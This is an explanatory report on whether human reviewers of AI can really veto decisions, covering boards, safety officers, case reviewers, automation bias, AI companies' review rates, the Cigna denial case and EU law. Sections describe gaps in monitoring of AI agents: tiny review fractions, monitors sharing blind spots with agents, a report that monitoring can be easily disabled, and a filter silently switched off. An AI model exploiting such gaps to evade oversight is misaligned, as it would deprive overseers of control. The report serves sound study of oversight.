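# Board oversight of AI risk and whether human reviewers can really say no

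## Who can say no, and what a real veto requires

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that build or use AI often tell customers and regulators that a person approves the important decisions. But that person may not have been able to refuse. This problem can arise at three levels of a company: the employee who checks single outputs or actions, the specialist who judges the system as a whole, and the directors who can stop a release that management wants.

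### One system, several approvals

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company develops and releases AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks such as moving money or changing files. Researchers first train and test the model in sealed computing environments called sandboxes. OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work, and finally outside customers get access. The company requires a safety review before each step forward.

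A safety officer is an employee whose job includes judging whether an AI system is safe enough to train, use or release. She signs a risk assessment, the most demanding form of which is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the company's rules require the safety officer's signature, she can hold up a training run or a launch by withholding it. At OpenAI, the equivalent judgement is advisory. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's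 leadership makes the final decision.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the person who can say no to a release is the chief executive or someone he designates. An executive can stop a model before launch or withdraw it afterwards. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the autumn of 2026. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that a policy executive of the company told a parliamentary committee that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough in alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. This episode shows that a release can be stopped, but not whether anybody could have stopped it against management's wishes.

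A board safety committee, a group of directors who oversee safety, exists for that harder case. It can act after management has said yes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The case reviewer approves or rejects single outputs, actions or alerts once the agent is in use, and she can stop only the item in front of her. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes one design in which the software suspends a sensitive action, such as permanently blocking a bank account, until a person responds. The action continues only if that person approves it. A rejection ends it, and if nobody answers in time, it ends or stays on hold.

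AI agents take many actions without waiting for human approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent read and search freely, that it send emails or modify files while notifying a user who can undo the change, and that it wait for explicit approval before it deletes data, sends money or publishes anything. Only the last group of actions has a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists two related arrangements. A human "on the loop" typically watches a system that acts without waiting for approval, and can intervene. A human "in command" decides whether and how to use the system at all. A company that says "in the loop" when it means "on the loop" overstates its control.

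### Vetoes, red lines and boards

A veto is the power to stop or delay a decision that management wants to make, until stated conditions are met. The case reviewer holds this power over one action at a time. The opposite of a veto is a rubber stamp, an approval the reviewer would have given whatever the evidence showed. On paper, a rubber stamp can look the same as an approval from a reviewer who could have refused, since both leave a signature and a date.

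AI developers also set red lines for themselves in advance. A red line is a condition under which a company has said it will stop or not proceed. Red lines usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards and decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and during development as well for a model with "Critical" capability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity, so the framework's 2025 statement that OpenAI has no Critical model is out of date. Two weeks before that publication, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the policy is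 also changing.

A red line is a rule that depends on someone having the power to veto. Someone has to determine that the model has reached the line, and someone has to act on that finding when colleagues would rather go ahead.

The board is supposed to be the last body that can say no. A board of directors is a small group, chosen by the shareholders in most companies, that appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and monitors the company's performance. Management, meaning the chief executive and the people who report to him, runs the business from day to day. Directors meet at intervals, and many of them have other jobs. They do not design products or schedule launches, so their traditional remedy for a decision they dislike is the drastic step of replacing the person who made it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version of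 the policy, welcomed the board's explicit right in that version to reverse leadership's decisions, because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive.

### Five conditions for a real veto

A person can hold any of these positions and still be unable to refuse. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" to describe an arrangement that looks supervised although "the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment". A capable reviewer with every means of refusing may still rubber-stamp a single decision, but a reviewer under fictional oversight can do little else. Kasneci and Kasneci present their article as a perspective piece and do not estimate how common the condition is, so its value is in describing the problem. They want companies to replace the claim that a human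 is in the loop with explicit tests of whether reviewers have expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection.

Their list, slightly rearranged and with one addition, gives five conditions for a real veto, any of which can fail while the others hold. The reviewer needs evidence she can check, the time and skill to judge it, the power to stop the decision, and safety from reprisal. Other people must also have a duty to obey her refusal.

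**Evidence.** In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside. They are skilled, and one of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can get saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes a safety researcher's complaint that none of them can read the company's internal messages. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without pre-approval, and that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it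 or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors may ask to speak to more people. The assessors have no veto, so this case bears only on access to evidence, where the company under review controls part of what its reviewers can learn and repeat.

**Time and skill.** Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column, imagines a team that used to review 50 decisions a day and now faces 500. If the team stays the same size, each decision gets a tenth of the attention, and review can become approval without anyone deciding that it should. Reviewers who have enough time may still lack the skill to catch errors. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered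 in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians were free to disagree with the AI throughout, but their accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and only 12.5% said without being asked that the AI had got worse. However, the researchers deliberately mismatched sound and picture in the last block, so some of the errors there may reflect poor evidence rather than a lack of skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

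**Power.** A Cloudflare security specialist quoted in Heute's *KI-Kontrolle durch Menschen oft nur Schein* says that someone who can report a problem but cannot stop the system is standing beside the loop. An experiment suggests that this position also changes how overseers see the situation. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a system that by the company's account cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that refuses all requests if it breaks down itself. The power to stop a system requires both a technical mechanism like this and a rule about who may give the order and whether that person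 needs anyone's permission.

**Safety from reprisal.** A reviewer's willingness to refuse depends on what she believes will happen to her if she does. Suppose a safety officer has the test results, weeks to study them and written authority to withhold her signature, but the executive whose launch she would delay sets her pay and can dismiss her. She then risks her pay and her job by refusing, but not by approving. Real cases are rarely so clear. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to its board to ask for independent safety audits, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The reported ground for the dismissals was that they had shared confidential information with an AI safety company, and OpenAI said that it fully agreed with the letter's recommendations.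 That does not establish reprisal, but colleagues who stayed may still have found it hard to tell why the three were dismissed.

A veto is real only if a rejection stops the action, and the plainest failure is software that carries out the action anyway. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) audited software that connects human approvals to the actions of AI agents. In four publicly available workflows for n8n, an automation tool, the protected action went ahead after the reviewer had chosen "Reject". Four workflows are not enough to tell how often this happens, but anyone checking only the log of the reviewer's clicks would have thought the veto worked in all four.

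People can also undo a refusal. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. It was therefore not a safety veto, but it shows that a board's decision can be reversed even when the board uses its strongest formal power.

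Kasneci and Kasneci come closest to this last condition when they recommend checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. It should be listed separately because a reviewer can meet every other requirement and still change nothing.

The five conditions establish that a person can refuse, but not that she wants to do the job properly. A company could satisfy all of them and appoint somebody who doesn't care. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a philosophical account on which an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control (she is not exhausted or drunk, for example) and fitting intentions, which the five conditions leave out.

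### The overseer and the organisation around her

Apart from skill and motive, the employer supplies nearly everything on these lists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a general framework that separates the work under supervision from the work of supervising. Its "task layer" contains the task, the AI system, any people who operate it, and the organisation of that work. Its "oversight layer" contains the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the oversight personnel, and the organisation of the oversight.

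In one of the framework's examples, a hospital uses an AI tool to flag possible bleeding on CT scans of the head. The tool, the radiologist who reads its flags and the clinical protocols make up the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for gradual decline in the tool's performance are the oversight personnel. The hours the hospital allots them for review and the channels through which they reach front-line staff belong to the organisation of oversight. If the audits miss errors, an investigator using the framework would examine both the oversight personnel and the organisation of oversight. Retraining the senior radiologist would fix the problem if she is careless, but not if she has only ten minutes a week for audits.

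Gaube and colleagues further divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Real-time oversight, the case reviewer's work, stops or corrects single outputs. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and can lead to retraining or redesign, and it includes much of a safety officer's work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. None of these exactly matches a board committee's role, although in the hospital example a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The categories describe roles, so one person may fill several. For example, the radiologist who uses the tool also oversees it each time she overrules it.

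Adding layers of oversight does not automatically increase control. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. The same can happen between levels of a company. A safety officer may sign off on a launch believing that the board committee will examine it closely, while the committee relies on her signature.

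### What a low override rate can mean

An outsider who wants to know whether a veto is real will probably ask first how often anyone uses it. The override rate is the share of proposals that a reviewer rejects or changes, and a rate near zero looks like proof of a rubber stamp. It isn't, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the share of proposals that contain a serious fault, *d* the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound proposals that she rejects by mistake. Then

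override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

An override rate of 1% can come from a reviewer who catches every fault or from one who misses most of them. Suppose two reviewers each assess 1,000 proposals and never reject a sound one, so that *f* is zero. If 1% of the first reviewer's proposals are faulty and she catches every fault, she rejects ten and no faulty proposal goes ahead. If 10% of the second reviewer's proposals are faulty and she catches one fault in ten, she also rejects ten, but 90 faulty proposals go ahead. A high override rate is no better as evidence of effective review, because a reviewer can reach one by rejecting sound work at random. Gaube and colleagues treat "appropriate reliance", which means intervening on errors and leaving good outputs alone, as part of the most demanding form of oversight, and they count the mistakes that overseers introduce among the risks.

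Good preparation lowers *p* before the reviewer sees anything. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's staff start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, before any formal finding, and they can reuse many safeguards from earlier releases. If they do this well, the Safety Advisory Group will have little left to object to. The veto can also work without being used, because an executive who expects the board committee to refuse a launch may never propose it. But there would also be no refusals on record if the committee approved everything it received and nobody feared a refusal.

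*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that designers track approvals and consider letting the agent act without asking when users always approve a certain type of action. This is sensible if users checked those actions and found nothing wrong, but if they had stopped checking, it removes the approval step where review had already failed. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which proposals were faulty, independently of what the reviewer decided. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore list the detection rate for deliberately planted errors alongside override rates and review times.

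## Why reviewers of single AI decisions come to approve nearly everything

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. People overlook problems that the machine did not flag, and they accept recommendations that other evidence contradicts. The term implies that the reviewer's thinking is at fault, and this is partly true, as with the physicians whose accuracy fell along with their AI's. But a careful person in a badly designed job will also end up approving nearly everything. Her employer decides how many cases she gets, which ones reach her and what she sees first. It also largely determines the consequences she faces for refusing and whether she ever hears about her mistakes.

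### More cases than anyone can read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about human review of the AI agents they use internally. Its authors work at Apollo Research and want the US government to set disclosure rules, so they have some reason to choose striking figures, but they show their calculations.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. A transcript, or "trajectory", is the record of what an agent did during a task. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read between one in 2 million and one in 1 million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues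 infer from the company's own reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding-agent trajectories were escalated to a person. The two companies' rates don't show which is more careful, because Anthropic's covers transcripts that people read and OpenAI's covers transcripts passed on for reading.

Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. That is quick for an audit, but the agent has usually finished by then. These reviewers are therefore not "in the loop" in the strict sense, and anything they don't review has in effect been approved.

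Hiring more reviewers would help only up to a point. If each of the 100,000 weekly flags took ten minutes to read, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers for the flags alone. Some work produces more text than any plausible staff could read. When OpenAI had roughly 10,000 coordinated agents work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous open problem in mathematics, they generated 130 billion tokens (word fragments) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much full-time.

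Where companies still expect a person to look at each item, work waiting for review piles up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on development inside Anthropic. A reviewer with a growing queue can let it grow, hand some of it to another AI system, or read less carefully. Companies have noticed this last response, and Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

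They also consider an emergency in which an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can process 50 a week. Clearing them takes 5,000 / 50 = 100 weeks, nearly two years. This assumes that every flag needs its own review, that no new ones arrive, and that staff can manage at most 50 a week. If *a* new cases also need review each week, the time becomes 5,000 / (50 − *a*) weeks. At 25 new cases a week, the wait doubles to 200 weeks, and at 50 or more the backlog never clears.

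The third assumption is the weakest. Fifty is roughly what Anthropic's reviewers handle in normal conditions, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that people could work faster in an emergency. Many of the 5,000 flags might also come from the same misbehaving group of agents. Someone could then shut down the group after reading a few of them. The example therefore works better as a warning about surges than as a forecast.

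### The software that chooses the cases

Somebody or something has to pick the 50. At Anthropic, a second layer of software removes likely false alarms from the monitors' flags and passes the rest to researchers who specialise in keeping AI systems under control, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Reviewers also see the raw transcripts through AI-written summaries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warn that developers now use AI to oversee AI so widely that people may struggle to verify the oversight system.

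However, a sensible system would have people review only a tiny percentage of activity, because most of what coding agents do is harmless. If software ranks cases well by risk, 50 well-chosen transcripts are far more useful than 50,000 random ones, and a company that made its staff read more would mostly waste their attention. The percentage of activity that people review is therefore a poor measure of oversight, and Pistillo and colleagues would rather measure how many faults get past everyone.

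Whether the reply succeeds depends on the ranking. The share of faults that a person finally catches is

*c* × *m* × *k* × *h*,

where *c* is the share of faults that occur where the monitors are running, *m* the share of those that the monitors flag, *k* the share of flagged faults that survive the second filter, and *h* the share of surviving faults that the human reviewer recognises. Take generous invented values of 95%, 80%, 50% and 90%. The system catches about 34% of faults. That is enormously better than reading 50 transcripts at random out of 50 million, where any given fault has a one-in-a-million chance of being read. But it still misses two faults in three, and a perfect human reviewer would raise the figure only to 38%, because most of the losses happen before she sees anything.

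The real values are largely unknown. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic admits that it has not extensively tested the summaries and the human review, and OpenAI has yet to set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be. Apollo Research has tested both companies' automated monitors by planting failures in real trajectories, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts provides limited reassurance. If a reviewer reads 50 and finds nothing wrong, the true fault rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate about one in twenty such samples would contain no faults. Across 50 million transcripts, that would mean nearly 3 million faulty ones.

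There are also specific reasons to doubt *c* and *m*. Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, especially when both are built on similar models. Anthropic's monitoring does not cover all agent use, and according to ai.rud.is, there are simple ways to disable it.

A filter can fail completely without anyone downstream noticing, as happened with another Anthropic system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that software meant to block dangerous biological and chemical requests did not run on traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on those platforms in that time. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged traffic reached review. A reviewer would have seen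 an empty queue and could not have told from it whether the filter had failed or there had been no dangerous requests.

### The recommendation comes first

Reviewers usually see the software's proposal before forming their own view of a case. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested how much this matters among experienced people in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

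Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* gives the fullest outline of the design. The researchers recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what causes what. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without it. All 61 had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its farms. To do so, they made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that one choice was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

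For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued for that option but was instructed not to distort the data and to give way if the evidence went against it. Because the agent's side was random, analysts would have matched it about half the time without its influence, whatever their own preferences. The analysts in the study matched it 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* breaks this down into 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for how to weight the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to include.

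A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the analyst goes along with whatever the agent favours in a share *s* of choices, and decides independently in the rest, agreeing half the time by chance. Her overall agreement rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2 = 0.86, so *s* = 0.72, which means that, if the model is right, the coin decided almost three in four of her choices.

Both options were reasonable, so analysts who followed a good argument for either made no mistake. The trial did not test whether they would have accepted a bad argument, so it would be wrong to conclude that they rubber-stamped 72% of their decisions. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that they studied only one task. The agent had less influence on the final advice. When it favoured expanding the programme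 to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, against 36% otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that this effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the researchers' main model (*p* = 0.069), but was in a simpler one (*p* = 0.037). By then the analysts had numerical results and a target to compare them with, so they probably relied less on the agent's opinion. The agent may still have affected those results by influencing the analysts' earlier choices.

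The trial does show that a person can do the work, sign the result and believe in it while an AI agent determines what it contains. About half the analysts (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them roughly as much as it influenced those who gave it the credit.

Older research found the same lack of self-knowledge without any AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The agents relied on those prices as heavily as students did but largely denied it, while the students admitted it. In another study the article describes, 50 professional readers examined mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult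 cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small group, but the result is evidence against the common assumption that expertise protects senior reviewers.

In a game described in PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, people kept a pre-selected option about 88% of the time. An approval screen with "Approve" already highlighted could have a high approval rate even if the software gives no reason to approve.

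### Refusing costs more, and mistakes stay hidden

Suppose a reviewer does have doubts. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to the proposal being faulty, *D* what it costs her to stop a sound one, and *L* what it costs her to let a faulty one through. She does better by refusing only if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *D*, which means *q* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If a missed fault would cost the company 99 times as much as a needless delay, the company should want the reviewer to refuse whenever *q*, the probability of a fault, is above 1%. But the reviewer doesn't bear the company's costs. If she refuses, she has to write an explanation and deal with an annoyed colleague that day. If she misses a fault, it may surface months later, if at all, and everyone who handled the case will share the blame. If the two outcomes seem about equally bad to her, she will approve anything she thinks is more likely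 sound than not, even if nobody tells her to.

Faster AI makes *D* larger. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that around 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input. If that figure is taken literally, removing the person would make such a session five times as fast, and everyone involved can see that. Once most of a process speeds up, the remaining slow steps limit its overall speed, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

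Paying reviewers for being right may do little to make them refuse more often. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in all. TecnoAndroid reports that people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When the researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions, far fewer people said they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. In the terms above, incentives can change *D* and *L*, but the suggestion had already changed *q*, and people who feel sure see no reason to refuse. These were volunteers answering quiz-like questions, though, and a professional who could lose a licence may respond more strongly to incentives.

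A reviewer might learn from experience if she found out which of her approvals were wrong, but she usually hears only about the sound proposals she blocked, because the people who made them complain. A faulty approval goes unnoticed until something breaks and somebody traces the failure back to it. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, illustrates how long detection can take. By the company's own account, the earliest of several incidents in its model evaluations happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office infers that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents, though the dates can't prove that. But anyone who had passed those runs as normal would have had no reason to doubt her judgement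 for three months.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

The best-known example comes from American health insurance, where the reviewers were approving denials of payment. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described the practice in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published in March 2023. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one the company accepted as grounds for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the system proposed denying payment, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches.

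Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Because the average comes from batches, it doesn't show that a doctor looked at each claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors clicked and submitted without opening the patient's file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting technology that matched codes and involved no AI, that it applied to common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. It also said that patients and doctors could appeal. This defence is partly fair. If a rule is correct and mechanical, a doctor adds little by rereading each case, and an honest company could say that it decides these cases by rule. But the doctor's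 signature implied a medical judgement, and because the review came after treatment, some patients were billed for care they had already received.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans and state law entitled them to a real review by a doctor. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed. The ruling came too early in the case to settle whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

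The reported process had most of the causes described above. The software chose the cases and recommended a decision on each, there were too many for doctors to read, and agreeing took one click. Doctors also got little feedback. They would hear of a wrongful denial only if the patient appealed, and the reporters found that Cigna expected few appeals.

### What the law counts as meaningful review

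European data protection law has had to decide when a reviewer's signature counts as human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

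Because the rule covers "solely" automated decisions, a company could try to avoid it by adding a person who always agrees. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 rule this out, at least on paper. They require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A doctor who signs denials in batches without opening the files would struggle to meet that standard. The United Kingdom has since put a similar test into statute. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it.

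In the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, had refused to explain in detail how it scored a woman whose loan application had failed. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. If the court had agreed, neither company would have been answerable under Article 22 of the GDPR, since the lender could say its employee had decided and the agency could say the lender had. The ruling matters for human review because the court considered what actually determines the outcome. A bank employee's formal right to ignore the score does not settle the question if a poor score nearly always leads to a refusal.

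In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The change would make such decisions easier to justify, but companies would still have to know which of their decisions are solely automated.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

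Article 14 sets no limit on cases per reviewer and no minimum detection rate. The awareness it requires is also a modest demand, since the estate agents could presumably have defined anchoring and still did not notice it in themselves. Both laws mainly cover decisions about people. A rejected loan applicant can ask who reviewed her case, but neither Article 22 nor Article 14 does much to govern how many transcripts an AI company reads from its own coding agents.

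### Remedies and how well they work

If reviewers defer because they see the AI's recommendation before forming a view, they could record their own view first. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who gave a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. Reviewers may also give up a view they have already formed. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already expressed a preference abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

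Recording reviewers' first judgements still lets an employer count how often they switched after seeing the recommendation and, where the right answer later becomes known, check whether switching helped. Without that record, the employer can't tell a reviewer who was persuaded from one who agreed all along.

Many approval procedures ask for an explanation only when the reviewer disagrees, which adds to the work of refusing. Requiring reasons for agreement as well would even this out, but reviewers could still write them without thinking. In the Anthropic trial, 77% of analysts explained at least one choice with arguments the agent had given them, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. A file full of such explanations would look like careful review. What people are accountable for seems to matter more than whether they write something down. Skitka,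 Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in a simulated flight task that participants made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is somewhat at odds with the weak effect of payments and penalties in the later experiments. Having to justify oneself to another person may work differently from money, but the tasks were also very different.

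**Workload limits.** Capping the number of cases per reviewer reduces exhaustion and haste but does little about the other causes. The 50 analysts who worked with an agent spent a median of 65 minutes on a single assignment, so they were not rushed, yet they still followed the agent. There is still a case for letting them use it, since only three of them made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 analysts who worked without it. That comparison is weak, however, because the 11 were less experienced and had chosen to work alone.

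A company that sets a cap must also decide what happens to the cases above it. If they wait until someone is free, the AI can work only as fast as its reviewers, and management will notice the delay and may hire more of them. If they go ahead unreviewed, the cap protects reviewers' attention but leaves the remaining decisions to the AI. A similar problem arises when an agent keeps working while a reviewer reads, even if she starts promptly. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

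## Who can stop a model release at the leading AI companies

Deciding whether to release a model takes longer than approving an agent's next action. A handful of people can spend weeks on the evidence, and one refusal may be enough to delay the launch. Judging by their published policies, most of the leading AI companies leave this decision entirely to management. OpenAI is the main exception, because a committee of its nonprofit's board can overrule the executives. More is public about this committee than about any similar body in the industry.

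### From test results to a launch at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff describe what a new model can do in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, points out that this recommendation is not binding and that management can even decide without the group's participation.

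OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees management's decisions. It became an independent board committee in September 2024, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman left the committee that year, so he no longer helped review decisions he had made as chief executive.

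OpenAI's management briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases. Under the 2024 arrangement, the committee and the full board could delay a launch until management had dealt with their concerns. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but it gives "the Board" the power to reverse a decision. These were company policies that OpenAI could rewrite without consulting anyone outside.

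### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later restructured to make it easier to raise money from investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, lists California's conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced very similar ones a day later.

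OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI therefore can't drop the promises in the memorandum on its own, whereas it could drop those in a safety framework.

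Under paragraph 8, the for-profit company's directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so they cannot properly answer a safety objection to a launch by saying that the company needs the revenue. The same rule covers the SSC's decisions.

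However, the colleague could reply that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead, which would be bad for humanity. She might be right. The mission and revenue would then both be reasons to launch. Although the rule removes an excuse, the motive would remain, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason had persuaded the board.

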